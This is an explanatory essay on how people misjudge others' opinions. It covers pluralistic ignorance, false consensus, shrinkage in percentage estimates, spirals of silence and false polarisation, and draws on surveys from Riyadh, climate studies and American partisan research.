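Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and each knew 15 of the other 29 on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages, 82% agreed and 92% guessed too low.

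These figures show how many men erred in the same direction, but not by how much. A man who guessed 80% when the truth was 87% counts as having guessed too low. There is also much more room below 87% than above it, so even careless guesses would tend to be low.

The men might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked with a list experiment. Some men saw a list of contentious policies and said only how many of them they supported. Others saw the same list with women's work added. If, say, the first group supported 2.0 policies on average and the second group 2.8, then about 80% must support women working outside the home, though no man has revealed his own view. The real experiment also gave 80%, close to the 82% who agreed openly. The researchers also asked the men to guess what other men truly believed, rather than how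 they had answered, and the guesses hardly changed. Most of the men do seem to support women working outside the home, and they do seem to underestimate how many other men agree.

The mistake also affected what the men did. The researchers told half of the men in Riyadh the true number of supporters in their session, and offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the true number, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 points higher among those who had. This also suggests that the low guesses were real beliefs, because correcting a careless answer shouldn't change what a man does for his wife's career.

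Both effects from the worked example appeared in these sessions. Men who opposed women working outside the home and men who favored it both underestimated support for it, but the opponents' average error was about 1.6 times as large.

A group can misjudge its members' opinion on a general principle without making the same mistake about every related opinion. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimate. The pattern was markedly different on three questions about how women's work affects the family.

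### Concern about climate change

Andre and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of error about climate change in a survey of 125 countries. About 69% of people said they would give 1% of their household income to fight it, but the average guess was that only 43% of people in their country would, which would make them a minority. Promising money in a survey costs nothing, so the 69% may be too high and the guesses less wrong than they look.

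Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate how many people in their country thought that humans were causing climate change, at least in part. In every country they guessed too low, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. But about 71% of people in Indonesia and 88% in Brazil hold this belief, so the typical guess in both countries was still a majority, around two-thirds.

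This may help to explain why the correction did so little. Geiger and colleagues gave some participants the true figure for their country and then measured several attitudes connected with climate action. The information had little effect on them. It may have made people slightly more willing to express their opinion, but the estimated effect was so small that it could easily have been zero. In Riyadh, similar information changed men's decisions. Perhaps people who already believe that most others agree with them are less affected by learning that the majority is even larger. The two experiments differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

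A 2013 Australian study, which Geiger and colleagues set out to extend, again found both effects. Australians greatly overestimated how many of their fellow citizens thought climate change wasn't happening, and climate sceptics overestimated the most.

### How common the error is, and where it is small

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 81 papers that measured people's beliefs about others outside the laboratory. It covers 434 beliefs and counts a guess as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. By this fairly generous rule, the majority guessed correctly on only 20% of the beliefs, and on more than 30% of them, over three-quarters of respondents were wrong. The wrong guesses also fell mostly on one side of the truth, a pattern that pluralistic ignorance would produce but random error usually would not.

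The meta-analysis doesn't show that groups misjudge their own opinion 80% of the time. Many of the beliefs were about things other than opinions, such as incomes or the number of immigrants, and many were about people outside the respondent's own group. Researchers also have little reason to measure a belief unless they suspect it is wrong. Bursztyn and Yang reduced this problem by including papers whether or not they were about misperception, but they could only include beliefs that someone had thought worth studying.

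They also found that errors about people in one's own group were substantially smaller than errors about outsiders. An Irish survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people, *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026), gives an example within one country. Both farmers and non-farmers were worried about climate change and willing to act on it. Non-farmers underestimated the farmers' worry and willingness, but farmers did not. Both groups underestimated the general public's worry and willingness. False consensus was also the larger effect in this survey, since people's own level of worry affected their guesses more than the error shared by the whole group did.

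*The Illusion of Disapproval* compared the share of people who accepted tattooed teachers with the share who thought teachers in general accepted them. The gap was about 70 points among secondary school students, 62 among university students and only 12 among practising teachers. The students' gaps are weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance, because students aren't teachers and were describing a different group. The 12-point gap is the better measure of how far teachers misjudge their colleagues.

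The Saudi results fit this pattern. Most men reported that they rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and their errors were very large on average. The men who discussed it often made very small errors. This is a correlation, and men who talk about the subject may be better informed for other reasons. Still, people seem to guess a group's opinion best when they have heard a lot from its members, as the farmers presumably had from other farmers and the men at Princeton had after a few months on campus.

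Specialists can misjudge their own field too. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, answered controversial questions and predicted their colleagues' answers. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but 17% did. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not reflect current opinion, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

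### Moderates who think they are outliers

A member of a majority can therefore believe that they are unusual. In a 1986 study that Schroeder and Prentice describe, Perkins and Berkowitz gave college students five statements about drinking, from strict to permissive. Almost two-thirds chose the moderate one, which allowed getting drunk occasionally if it did no harm to grades or responsibilities. That made the median student a moderate. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60% picked one of them as the general campus attitude.

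At least some of the moderate students must have thought they were stricter than their campus. If one of them had said, "I'm not a moderate here, I'm on the cautious side," they would have been sincere but wrong. Some students may have taken "campus attitude" to mean how people behaved at parties, and so described that behavior rather than the average opinion. But a student who uses behavior at parties to judge where their own views stand will make the same mistake.

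The direction of the mistake varies between groups. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates each thought they were more sympathetic to the other group than their peers were. A 1972 study found that students at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were, so an average student could feel rather conservative. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a 1968 survey in which most white Americans substantially overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. A white opponent of segregation could then have felt more radical than they were.

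False consensus alone doesn't mislead a person exactly at the median. Pluralistic ignorance moves everyone's estimate in the same direction, so even that person can be wrong about where their view stands.

The minimum-wage example from the discussion of false consensus shows how it can combine with pluralistic ignorance. The median person wants $12, and people estimate the median by giving two-thirds weight to evidence about other people and one-third to their own position. Suppose campaigners for a large increase have been so prominent that the evidence seems to point to $15. Someone who wants $12 will then put the median at $14 and wrongly think they are $2 below the middle. Someone who wants $15 will put the median at $15 and think their view is central, though it is $3 above the actual median.

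If "moderate" means within $1.50 of the median, the moderates want between $10.50 and $13.50, but the people who think they are moderate want between $12.75 and $17.25. Only those who want between $12.75 and $13.50 correctly call themselves moderate. Those who want more than that, up to $17.25, wrongly call themselves moderate, and those who want between $10.50 and $12.75, including the median person, wrongly say they are not.

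## Where misjudgements of others' opinions come from

In the minimum-wage example, people misjudged the median because campaigners for a large increase were easier to notice than anyone else. Even without the campaigners, Maria would hear mostly from friends and relatives, whose views may not be typical of the country. And if she had good information but wasn't sure of it, she might cautiously guess a figure near the middle. Researchers have developed each of these explanations in some detail, and the explanations predict different mistakes.

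### Generalising from friends

People tend to spend time with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) describes how this could distort a person's guesses about a whole country. In its social sampling model, someone estimating how common a view is searches their memory for people they know.

Suppose 60% of a country votes for a red party and 40% for a blue one, and that 72% of a red voter's friends vote red. She realises that her friends are more like her than the country is, so she leaves out the tenth of them who are most like her, all of them red voters. Of the rest, 69% vote red. She remembers only nine in ten of these red voters, so she estimates that 62% of the country votes red. A blue voter goes through the same steps, leaving out some blue friends. The table shows the results when friendships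 are strongly divided by party and when they are more mixed.

| | Red share of own circle | After leaving out the most similar friends | Final estimate of the red vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red voter, divided friendships | 72% | 69% | 62% |
| Blue voter, divided friendships | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Red voter, mixed friendships | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| Blue voter, mixed friendships | 56% | 62% | 56% |

When friendships are divided by party, there is a false consensus effect of 20 points. When friendships are mixed, red voters show false uniqueness. Because they correct for a bias they hardly have, they think their party is rarer than it is, and rarer than blue voters think it is.

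Homophily alone doesn't make people misjudge the country on average. With divided friendships, the average red share of people's circles is 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 42 = 60%, the true figure. The average final estimate is only 54%, but that error comes from forgetting. Friendships can produce a shared error if a few people belong to very many circles. Giese and Hoffmann (2023), in *Socializing social sampling models*, cite work by Lerman and colleagues showing that if only the popular members of a group do something, the others should overestimate how common it is.

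Galesic and colleagues tested the link with homophily by asking 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten characteristics. Six of the ten showed false consensus and four showed false uniqueness in the United States, compared with two and eight in Germany. False consensus tended to be larger for characteristics on which people's circles were more alike, with a correlation of 0.50 in the United States and 0.61 in Germany. Each correlation rests on only ten characteristics, so both are imprecise.

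For *Homophily and minority-group size explain perception biases in social networks*, Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2019) surveyed 300 people in Germany, South Korea and the United States. Participants reported traits such as whether they smoked or attended worship, and estimated how common each trait was among the people they met and in their country. Among participants with like-minded circles, those with a minority trait overestimated how common it was, and those without it underestimated. Among participants with mixed circles, these errors were much smaller or went in the opposite direction.

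Lee and colleagues then showed that friendships could produce such errors even if people counted perfectly. They simulated networks that grew one person at a time. Newcomers preferred to link to well-connected people and, to an adjustable degree, to people of their own type. Each person's estimate was the minority's share of their own contacts. If everyone links only to their own type, members of the minority see only each other and think they are 100% of the network. That estimate is five times the true figure for a 20% minority, but only two and a half times the true figure for a 40% minority.

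Maria might try to correct for the bias her friends introduce by asking them what they think the country wants. In the simulations, pooling estimates with contacts helped in mixed networks but made no notable difference in like-minded ones, because friends who know the same sort of people make the same mistake.

The weak point in these studies is that they rely on people's descriptions of their own friends. A survey of the Dutch population, first reported in *Social Sampling Explains Apparent Biases in Judgments of Social Environments* (Galesic et al., 2012), suggests that these descriptions are good. When averaged, people's descriptions of their circles matched the country more closely than their guesses about the country did. But an average can hide many individual errors, and nobody checked the descriptions against the friends' own answers.

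Giese and Hoffmann questioned 108 of the 112 students who had just started a psychology degree at the University of Konstanz, and 104 of them again six months later. The students reported their own habits, named the classmates they knew, and estimated the habits of their acquaintances and of the whole class. At the start, students reported an average of about 5.3 alcoholic drinks a week but guessed 7.7 for the class. Their acquaintances reported 5.6 on average, and the students guessed 7.5 for them, so the students were nearly as wrong about people they knew as about the class. They described their acquaintances' meat eating fairly accurately but still overestimated the class's. Giese and Hoffmann also compared statistical models of how the students might have guessed, and the best-fitting one did not use information about the students' own circles.

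In November, students thought their class studied 7.9 hours a week outside university, and they gave the same figure in May. Over that time, the hours that students reported studying fell from 10.7 to 6.2, so the same guess went from an underestimate to an overestimate.

As in the Princeton studies, the students may not have answered honestly. Some things about friends are also easier to know than others. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, report that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking them how they themselves will vote. Perhaps Maria knows her friends' politics better than the students knew each other's drinking, but that would not make her friends typical of the country.

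### Seeing oneself as average

If people generalise from others like themselves, tall people should overestimate how tall others are. Proto and Sgroi tested this with students at the University of Warwick. The students reported their own height, weight, political views and happiness, then estimated the averages for all students there, and were paid more for accurate answers. Taller and heavier students thought more people were tall and heavy than other students did. Students on the political fringes thought their views were more representative than they were, and very happy and very sad students made the same mistake about their moods. In each case, students at the extremes thought they were closer to the middle than they were.

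Differences in how people use rating scales can't explain the results for height and weight, because both are measured in standard units. Homophily is a less obvious explanation for height than for politics, since students see hundreds of strangers and can judge their height at a glance. Proto and Sgroi suggest that tall people do have taller friends, but also that people may like to think of their own qualities as normal.

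Wishful thinking seems to play a smaller part than one might expect. In the Dutch survey, people appeared to rate themselves too favourably on most characteristics but too unfavourably on others. Galesic and colleagues later found that the direction of the error depended mainly on how the characteristic was distributed in the population. Most people have little work stress and little wealth. Someone who underestimates these majorities will overestimate other people's stress and wealth, and so will think their own position is better than it is on stress and worse than it is on wealth. The correlation between the shape of the distribution and the error was above 0.9 in the Netherlands, the United States and Germany. The desirability of the characteristic made little difference.

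When a characteristic, such as number of friends, was spread evenly around the middle, people at the low end placed themselves too high and people at the high end placed themselves too low. Opinions on the minimum wage, like Maria's, are probably spread more like this than like wealth.

The American and German participants placed themselves more accurately when they thought about everyone else first. Their direct estimates of their position in the population had a median correlation of 0.58 with the truth. When the researchers instead calculated each person's position from their estimate of the whole distribution, the correlation was 0.79. The typical error was still about 23 percentile points, compared with 25 for the direct estimates. Maria might do better by estimating how opinion is spread before deciding where she stands, but she could still be far off.

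### Guessing under uncertainty

People also make large mistakes about facts unrelated to their friends' opinions. Americans overestimate the shares of the population who are immigrants, Muslims or gay, and underestimate the shares who are white or Christian. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of this error would arise when estimating any percentage, whereas a common explanation is that people fear certain groups or see them too often on television. In laboratory studies, people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones even when estimating what share of dots on a screen are white.

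This can be a sensible way to guess. Suppose the first three trees you see of a new species are very tall. The species is probably tall, but you may have seen unusually tall examples, so your best guess at its average height lies between the height of those three and that of trees in general. Similarly, a person with a weak impression that a group is tiny should allow for the possibility that they have overlooked some of its members.

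Landy and colleagues turn this into a formula using odds. If a share is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a share of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for a share of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the formula, a person mixes the log-odds of the share they perceive with the log-odds of a typical share, which is called the prior:

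reported log-odds = w × perceived log-odds + (1 − w) × prior log-odds

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the person trusts their information more. If w is 0.5 and the prior is 50%, the person halves the log-odds of what they perceive, because the prior's log-odds are 0.

| True share, correctly perceived | Log-odds | Halved | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 60% |
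| 20% | −1.39 | −0.69 | 33% |
| 5% | −2.94 | −1.47 | 19% |

Nobody in this example has unrepresentative friends, reads slanted news or dislikes anyone. The errors come entirely from caution.

Landy and colleagues applied the formula to two surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated figures such as the share of Muslims or of people aged 65 and over. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share of people born abroad. The average guess erred in the predicted direction for 95 of the 98 figures in the first survey and 19 of the 20 in the second. In the first survey, the guesses were typically 17 percentage points from the truth but only 6 from the formula's predictions. In the second, they were typically 9 points from the truth and 5 from the predictions. The researchers chose the weight and the prior to fit these same guesses, which makes the match somewhat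 less impressive, but two adjustable numbers are very few for fitting 98 averages.

People in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet in most of the countries they guessed less than the formula predicts for a group of that size, which is why the correction matters. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to Americans' estimates of several minorities. In spring 2025, the polling company YouGov ran an experiment with 3,906 Americans and again found that people greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

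A person's percentile is also a percentage, so the same caution could distort where people place themselves. Suppose "moderate" means being in the middle third of opinion. With the weight and prior above, someone at the 20th percentile would report being at the 33rd, and someone at the 80th would report the 67th. So 60% of people would place themselves in the middle third. These studies did not test this for political opinions, but if it holds there, people would often wrongly call themselves moderate even with excellent information.

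Shrinkage towards 50% can explain much of pluralistic ignorance. With the same weight and prior, a man in Riyadh who correctly sensed that 87% of the others supported women working outside the home would guess 72%. Most men would therefore guess too low even if nobody had hidden his opinion.

If people's guesses are an average of the true share and a prior, a majority will believe it is a minority only if the prior is well below 50%. In the climate survey by Andre and colleagues, 69% would give money, but the average guess was 43%. With equal weight on the true share and the prior, the prior would have to be about 20% to produce that guess. People may have such a prior, but that leaves unexplained why they expect so few others to be generous.

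Shrinkage gives the same answer to everyone who has the same information, so it doesn't by itself produce false consensus. It can't explain why the tall and short students at Warwick gave different averages. It also doesn't fit a result in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how much people's understanding of words varies. Over most of the range of real agreement, participants thought that about two-thirds of the others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Shrinkage alone would have raised those guesses to 50% at most. Two-thirds is also what Dawes's argument recommends to someone whose only evidence is their own answer.

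Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, raise a further objection to Guay and colleagues. When they showed people sets of faces of which 45% were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, and shrinkage towards a prior of 50% or less can't raise an estimate above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that people notice and remember members of minorities more because they stand out. In another of their experiments, people overestimated Black faces more than White ones when each made up 25% of the set. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, dispute that the overestimation has anything to do with society, since people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication in support of their view, but accept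 that shrinkage probably contributes too.

It also matters whether shrinkage changes what people believe or only the number they write down. Landy and colleagues allow for both. If Maria knows that few people share her view but can't turn this into an accurate percentage, she isn't wrong about where she stands. Correcting her number should have little effect on what she does, whereas the correction in Riyadh changed what some of the men did.

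### Misleading public signals

Even someone who is good with numbers and has a representative circle can misjudge others' opinions if people don't say what they think. *Sources of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a scoping review (a study that maps the research on a question), sorts the possible causes of shared misperceptions into the information available to people, the mental shortcuts they use, and the conclusions they want to reach. Friends and public debate are sources of information, while shrinkage is closer to a shortcut.

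Public debate misleads when one side speaks more than the other. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 favor a policy and 40 oppose it. If 20 supporters and 30 opponents speak up, anyone who counts voices will conclude that 60% are opposed. Supporters who draw this conclusion have another reason to keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. News coverage can have a similar effect, for example when broadcasters spend hours covering a small protest.

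Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how such errors grow and fade. A population is choosing between an old norm and a new one. Each person has a private attitude y, from −1 (firmly for the old norm) to 1 (firmly for the new one), and a belief ỹ about the average attitude of everyone else. At each step, they can speak for the new norm (x = 1), speak for the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0). They choose whatever gives the highest value of

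bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

In this formula, b is the benefit of backing the new norm and c is the cost of speaking at all. The weight k₁ measures how much people mind acting against their own attitude, and k₂ measures how much they mind going against what they think others want.

Suppose, with invented values, that b = 0, c = 0.2 and k₁ = k₂ = 0.5. A woman with an attitude of 0.6 favours the new norm but believes that the average attitude is −0.8. Speaking for the new norm is worth −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.3 to her, and speaking for the old one is worth −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.1. Silence is worth 0, so she says nothing. Her neighbour favours the new norm more weakly, at 0.4, and believes that everyone else is firmly against it, at −1. Speaking for the old norm is worth 0.1 to him, so he supports it publicly even though he privately opposes it.

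Gavrilets and colleagues ran simulations of 10,000 people who adjust their attitudes and beliefs after each step. Their attitudes move towards what they have just done, what others are doing, and whatever is beneficial. Their beliefs about others move towards their own attitudes, the behavior they observe, and whatever is beneficial. In these simulations, pluralistic ignorance could appear even without silence or lying. When someone's attitude changes before their behavior does, nobody else can see the change, so beliefs about the group lag behind its real attitudes until enough people act differently.

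In the model, the size and duration of the error depended on how strictly a society enforced its norms. In "loose" societies, which tolerate deviance, attitudes changed quickly and beliefs about others lagged behind, so pluralistic ignorance peaked high and soon fell. In "tight" societies, which punish deviance, both changed more slowly, and the error was smaller but lasted longer. The error eventually disappeared in both kinds of society, but local errors could persist in a version of the model where people observed only their neighbours in a network.

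Gavrilets and colleagues present no data of their own with the model. They chose how tightness affects each weight on theoretical grounds, and they assume that everyone can see the population's average behavior, which leaves out unrepresentative friends. The timescale is also very flexible. They suggest that 500 steps might take 50 to 100 days for a habit such as recycling, and 10 to 40 years for opinions about abortion. A single survey can therefore hardly contradict the model, because a larger error in loose countries may mean that the survey was taken when their error was at its peak, and a larger error in tight countries may mean that the loose countries had already passed theirs.

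### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose 80% of a country supports a policy. The table shows the level of support people would guess if only one of the explanations were true. In the first row, supporters' social circles are 90% supportive, opponents' are 40% supportive, and everyone assumes the country matches their own circle. In the second, everyone correctly perceives the 80% but guesses a figure halfway between 80% and 50% in log-odds. In the third, every opponent speaks up but only a quarter of supporters do, and everyone guesses from the share of voices they hear.

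| | Supporters' guess | Opponents' guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded friends | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Shrinkage | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Quiet supporters | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Having like-minded friends produces false consensus, but it doesn't lead everyone to make the same error. Shrinkage and quiet supporters can each cause that shared error, though neither produces false consensus. Surveys often find both patterns at once, as in Riyadh, so there is probably more than one cause.

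Shrinkage and silence are harder to tell apart because both make an 80% majority look smaller, but they have opposite effects when support is low. If only 20% of the country supports the policy, shrinkage raises the average guess to 33%, while quiet supporters lower it to about 6%. So researchers can compare the same opinion across places with different levels of support. If shrinkage is the cause, people should overestimate support when it is below 50%, underestimate it when it is above 50%, and make no error at 50%. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a survey of 60 countries with roughly this pattern for affirmative action, where people underestimated approval in countries where most approved and overestimated it where most did not. They take this as a sign that these countries are near a tipping point, but shrinkage predicts the same pattern without any assumption about which way opinion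 is moving.

Surveys that follow one population over several years would better distinguish lag from shrinkage. If people's beliefs about others' attitudes lag behind those attitudes, they should underestimate support for a view while it is spreading and overestimate it while it is declining, even when support is exactly 50%. If their estimates instead shrink towards 50%, they should make no error at that point. The Konstanz students' unchanging guess about study time looks like a lag, but they may also have known very little and given a typical figure both times.

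To measure how friends affect people's guesses about others' opinions, researchers need the friends' anonymous answers, which Giese and Hoffmann had, and a record of what those friends say openly. If Maria's guess about the country follows her friends' private answers, she is generalising from their real opinions, but her friends are an unrepresentative sample. If it follows only what they say aloud, she is also missing the opinions they keep to themselves.

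## Perceived polarisation: how far apart people think the sides are

Maria calls herself a moderate because her view on the minimum wage falls between her brother's and her friend's. People often do the same with political parties. They picture the two sides, see that their own view lies between them, and conclude that they are moderate. If they imagine the sides further apart than they are, many ordinary supporters of each party will seem to be in the middle.

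Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe two sides' opinions are. False polarisation is the amount by which perceived polarisation exceeds the measured distance. If people think two parties' supporters stand 4 points apart on a scale, but the supporters' own answers are 3 points apart, false polarisation is 1 point. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* also applies it to overestimates of how consistent each side's ideology is.

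Neither term refers to dislike, which political scientists call affective polarisation. How much two sides dislike each other can differ from how much they disagree. People can also misjudge how much the other side dislikes them. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) examined this before and after the 2020 American election, using a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Before the election, Democrats and Republicans rated each other's party at about 19 and 18, and their guesses about the other side's ratings were accurate on average. After it, the real ratings were about 3 points warmer, but people guessed that they were about 1 point colder. This could have happened without any change in opinions about policy.

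### Naive realism

In 1995 Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner, Andrew Ward and Lee Ross, who had led the sandwich-board study, proposed an explanation for why people exaggerate disagreement. They started from naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it really is. If I assume this, I expect other reasonable people who look at the same facts to agree with me. When someone disagrees, I may conclude that ideology or self-interest has biased them, and so expect their opinions to be more extreme than they are.

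Maria might think that she favors a higher minimum wage because she has looked at the evidence, and that her brother opposes it because he is devoted to free markets. She might also suspect that many people on her own side are just following their party. Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012), in *Political Polarization Projection*, quote Robinson and his co-authors as saying that people tend to think themselves less biased than their opponents and, to a lesser degree, less biased than "those who share their general ideological position". Maria and her brother can therefore each feel like a reasonable person surrounded by ideologues on both sides, and if they use "moderate" to mean "sensible", both will call themselves moderate.

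Researchers have found that people exaggerate disagreement on many subjects. In a 1972 study, Robyn Dawes and two colleagues found that students at the University of Oregon overestimated the gap between the opinions of "hawks", who supported the Vietnam War, and "doves", who opposed it. Later studies found similar errors about abortion, affirmative action and which books English departments should teach.

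### A typical Democrat who looks moderate

Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* describes a survey in which the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra asked 510 randomly selected Americans to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, with 4 as the midpoint. Participants also said where they thought typical Democratic and Republican voters stood.

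| | Average self-placement | Average guess about the typical voter |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Republicans | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Distance between them | 1.1 | 2.2 |

People thought that the two sides were twice as far apart as they had placed themselves, so there were 1.1 points of false polarisation.

A Democrat at 3.4 is exactly typical of her party, but to anyone who believes the party stands at 2.9, she looks half a point closer to the centre than the typical Democrat, which is nearly halfway from 2.9 to the midpoint. If Democrats' positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, about 66% of them are to the right of 2.9. If they all believed that the typical Democrat was at 2.9, two-thirds of them would think they were more moderate than that, although only half of them are more moderate than the actual typical Democrat. This could happen even if they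 all placed themselves correctly, because their mistake is about the party's position.

Most Democrats probably don't make quite this mistake, however, because people's errors were mainly about the other side. Democrats placed their own party only slightly too far to the left, but placed Republicans nearly a point too far to the right. Republicans were fairly accurate about their own party but placed Democrats much too far to the left. So it is mainly Republicans who would tell the Democrat at 3.4 that she isn't like other Democrats.

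Her own error has a less obvious effect. Suppose she puts her party at 3.3 and the Republicans at 5.4. If she thinks of moderates as people who stand between the two sides, her idea of the middle widens from 1.1 points to 2.1 and now includes her. If she thinks of the middle as the halfway point, she will put it at 4.35 when it is really at 3.95, and will think she is almost a full point left of it when she is really about half a point left. Exaggerating only the other side's position can therefore make a person feel more moderate or less, depending on what they compare themselves with.

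### Who sees the widest gap

Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, analysed more than 20,000 responses to the American National Election Study, a long-running national survey, from 1970 to 2008. On ten issues, people placed themselves and the two parties on a seven-point scale, such as one running from cutting government services to providing many more of them. The perceived gap between the parties was typically about twice the measured gap between self-described Democrats and Republicans. Both gaps nearly doubled over the period, so the perceived gap remained about twice the measured one.

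The survey asked about "the Democratic party" and "the Republican party", but the researchers compared the answers with the opinions of ordinary supporters. Someone who was thinking of members of Congress might have placed them correctly and still been counted as wrong. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, report that people who are asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" tend to think of politically engaged ideologues. However, Levendusky and Malhotra asked about typical voters and still found a perceived gap twice the real size, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

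People differed greatly in how wide a gap they saw, and Independents, who identified with neither party, saw the narrowest. Democrats and Republicans saw both parties as more extreme than Independents did, and exaggerated the other party's position most. This is a problem for naive realism as a complete explanation, because Independents presumably also believe they see things as they are.

People who identified strongly with their party saw a wider gap between the sides, and so did people with extreme opinions. The same person also saw a wider gap on issues where their own opinion was more extreme, so these people weren't just choosing the ends of every scale. The gap was widest among people whose extreme opinions matched their party's side. People who saw wide gaps were also more likely to vote, give money and try to persuade others. Anyone who learns about politics from its most active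 participants will therefore hear mostly from people who see the country as deeply divided.

Respondents also misplaced both parties in the same direction on some issues. On equal roles for women, for example, they thought both Democrats and Republicans were more conservative than the parties really were. Westfall and colleagues suggest that people tend to put one party on each side of the scale's midpoint, wherever the parties really are. If most supporters of both parties are on the liberal side, a person at the midpoint will think they stand between the parties when they are really more conservative than both.

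People with extreme views see more polarisation. Van Boven and colleagues argue that this is because people assume others feel as strongly about their own opinions as they do, which they call polarisation projection. Unlike false consensus, it affects how people see both sides. A keen supporter of Barack Obama will expect more people to support him strongly, and more to oppose him strongly, than a lukewarm supporter will.

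Van Boven and colleagues tested this shortly before the 2008 presidential election. They asked a national sample to rate Obama and John McCain on a five-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Participants also raised and lowered five bars to show how they thought other Americans would answer. The researchers calculated the spread of these estimates, which would be 0 if everyone were neutral and 2 if everyone were at one end or the other. Among the 848 people who gave complete answers, those with stronger opinions of a candidate tended to estimate a wider spread, with an average correlation of 0.26. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for false consensus and strength of party identification.

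In another of their studies, 129 people described how they had formed their opinion of Obama's health care plans. Those who thought that learning new information had shaped their own opinion also tended to think it had shaped other people's (a correlation of 0.35). So a person who has thought hard and feels strongly may imagine that most others, on both sides, have done the same.

But seeing more polarisation isn't always a mistake. In the election study, participants guessed on average that ratings had a spread of 1.48 for Obama and 1.46 for McCain, while the spread of their own ratings, by the same measure, was about 1.67 and 1.60. On average, people thought the country was less divided over the candidates than it was, and those with strong opinions were often closer to the truth. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because support for a candidate a few weeks before an election is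 probably more divided than opinion about most policies.

Like false consensus, polarisation projection can make someone with an extreme opinion think it less unusual than it is.

### One answer or twenty tokens

Most of these studies asked people to describe each side with a single number. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, thought this might distort the results. In five studies, they asked 9,405 American adults for their own opinion on abortion, border control or gun control on an 11-point scale. Many then placed 20 tokens for each party on the same scale to show where 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans would stand. On the abortion scale, 0 meant that the law should never forbid abortion, and 10 meant that it should never permit it (Annenberg School for Communication, *New Study Reveals Democrats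 and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity*).

The average position of a person's tokens shows where they think the typical party member stands, and the spread shows how much they think members differ. In the study whose 2,069 participants best matched the American population, people did not consistently exaggerate how extreme the average party member was. On average, Democrats placed Republicans 0.07 points less extreme than they really were, and Republicans placed Democrats 0.02 points more extreme. The largest average error was in Republicans' view of their own party, which they thought was about a quarter of a point more extreme than it was. Many people overestimated a party's extremity, but about as many underestimated it, so their errors largely cancelled out in the averages.

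People's larger mistake was to think that the members of each party were less than half as spread out as they really were. The standard deviations of people's tokens were about 1.5 points too small on average, and the error was nearly as large for their own party as for the other.

Underestimating how much opinions vary within a party can by itself make an ordinary member feel unusually moderate. Suppose that a party's members average 3 on the 11-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and that their opinions roughly follow a bell curve. A member at 5, the midpoint, knows the average but thinks that the standard deviation is only 1.3. She will believe that about 6% of her party is at 5 or above, when the true figure is about 24%. She therefore thinks she is a rare moderate, even though she is right about her own opinion and the party's average.

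Dias, Lelkes and Pearl also tested whether the method of asking matters by randomly assigning people either to give a single number for each party or to place tokens. The table shows the distance between the parties as a range across the three issues.

| | Distance between the parties, in points |
|---|---|
| People who gave one number | 5.7 to 6.4 |
| People who placed tokens | 4.8 to 5.2 |
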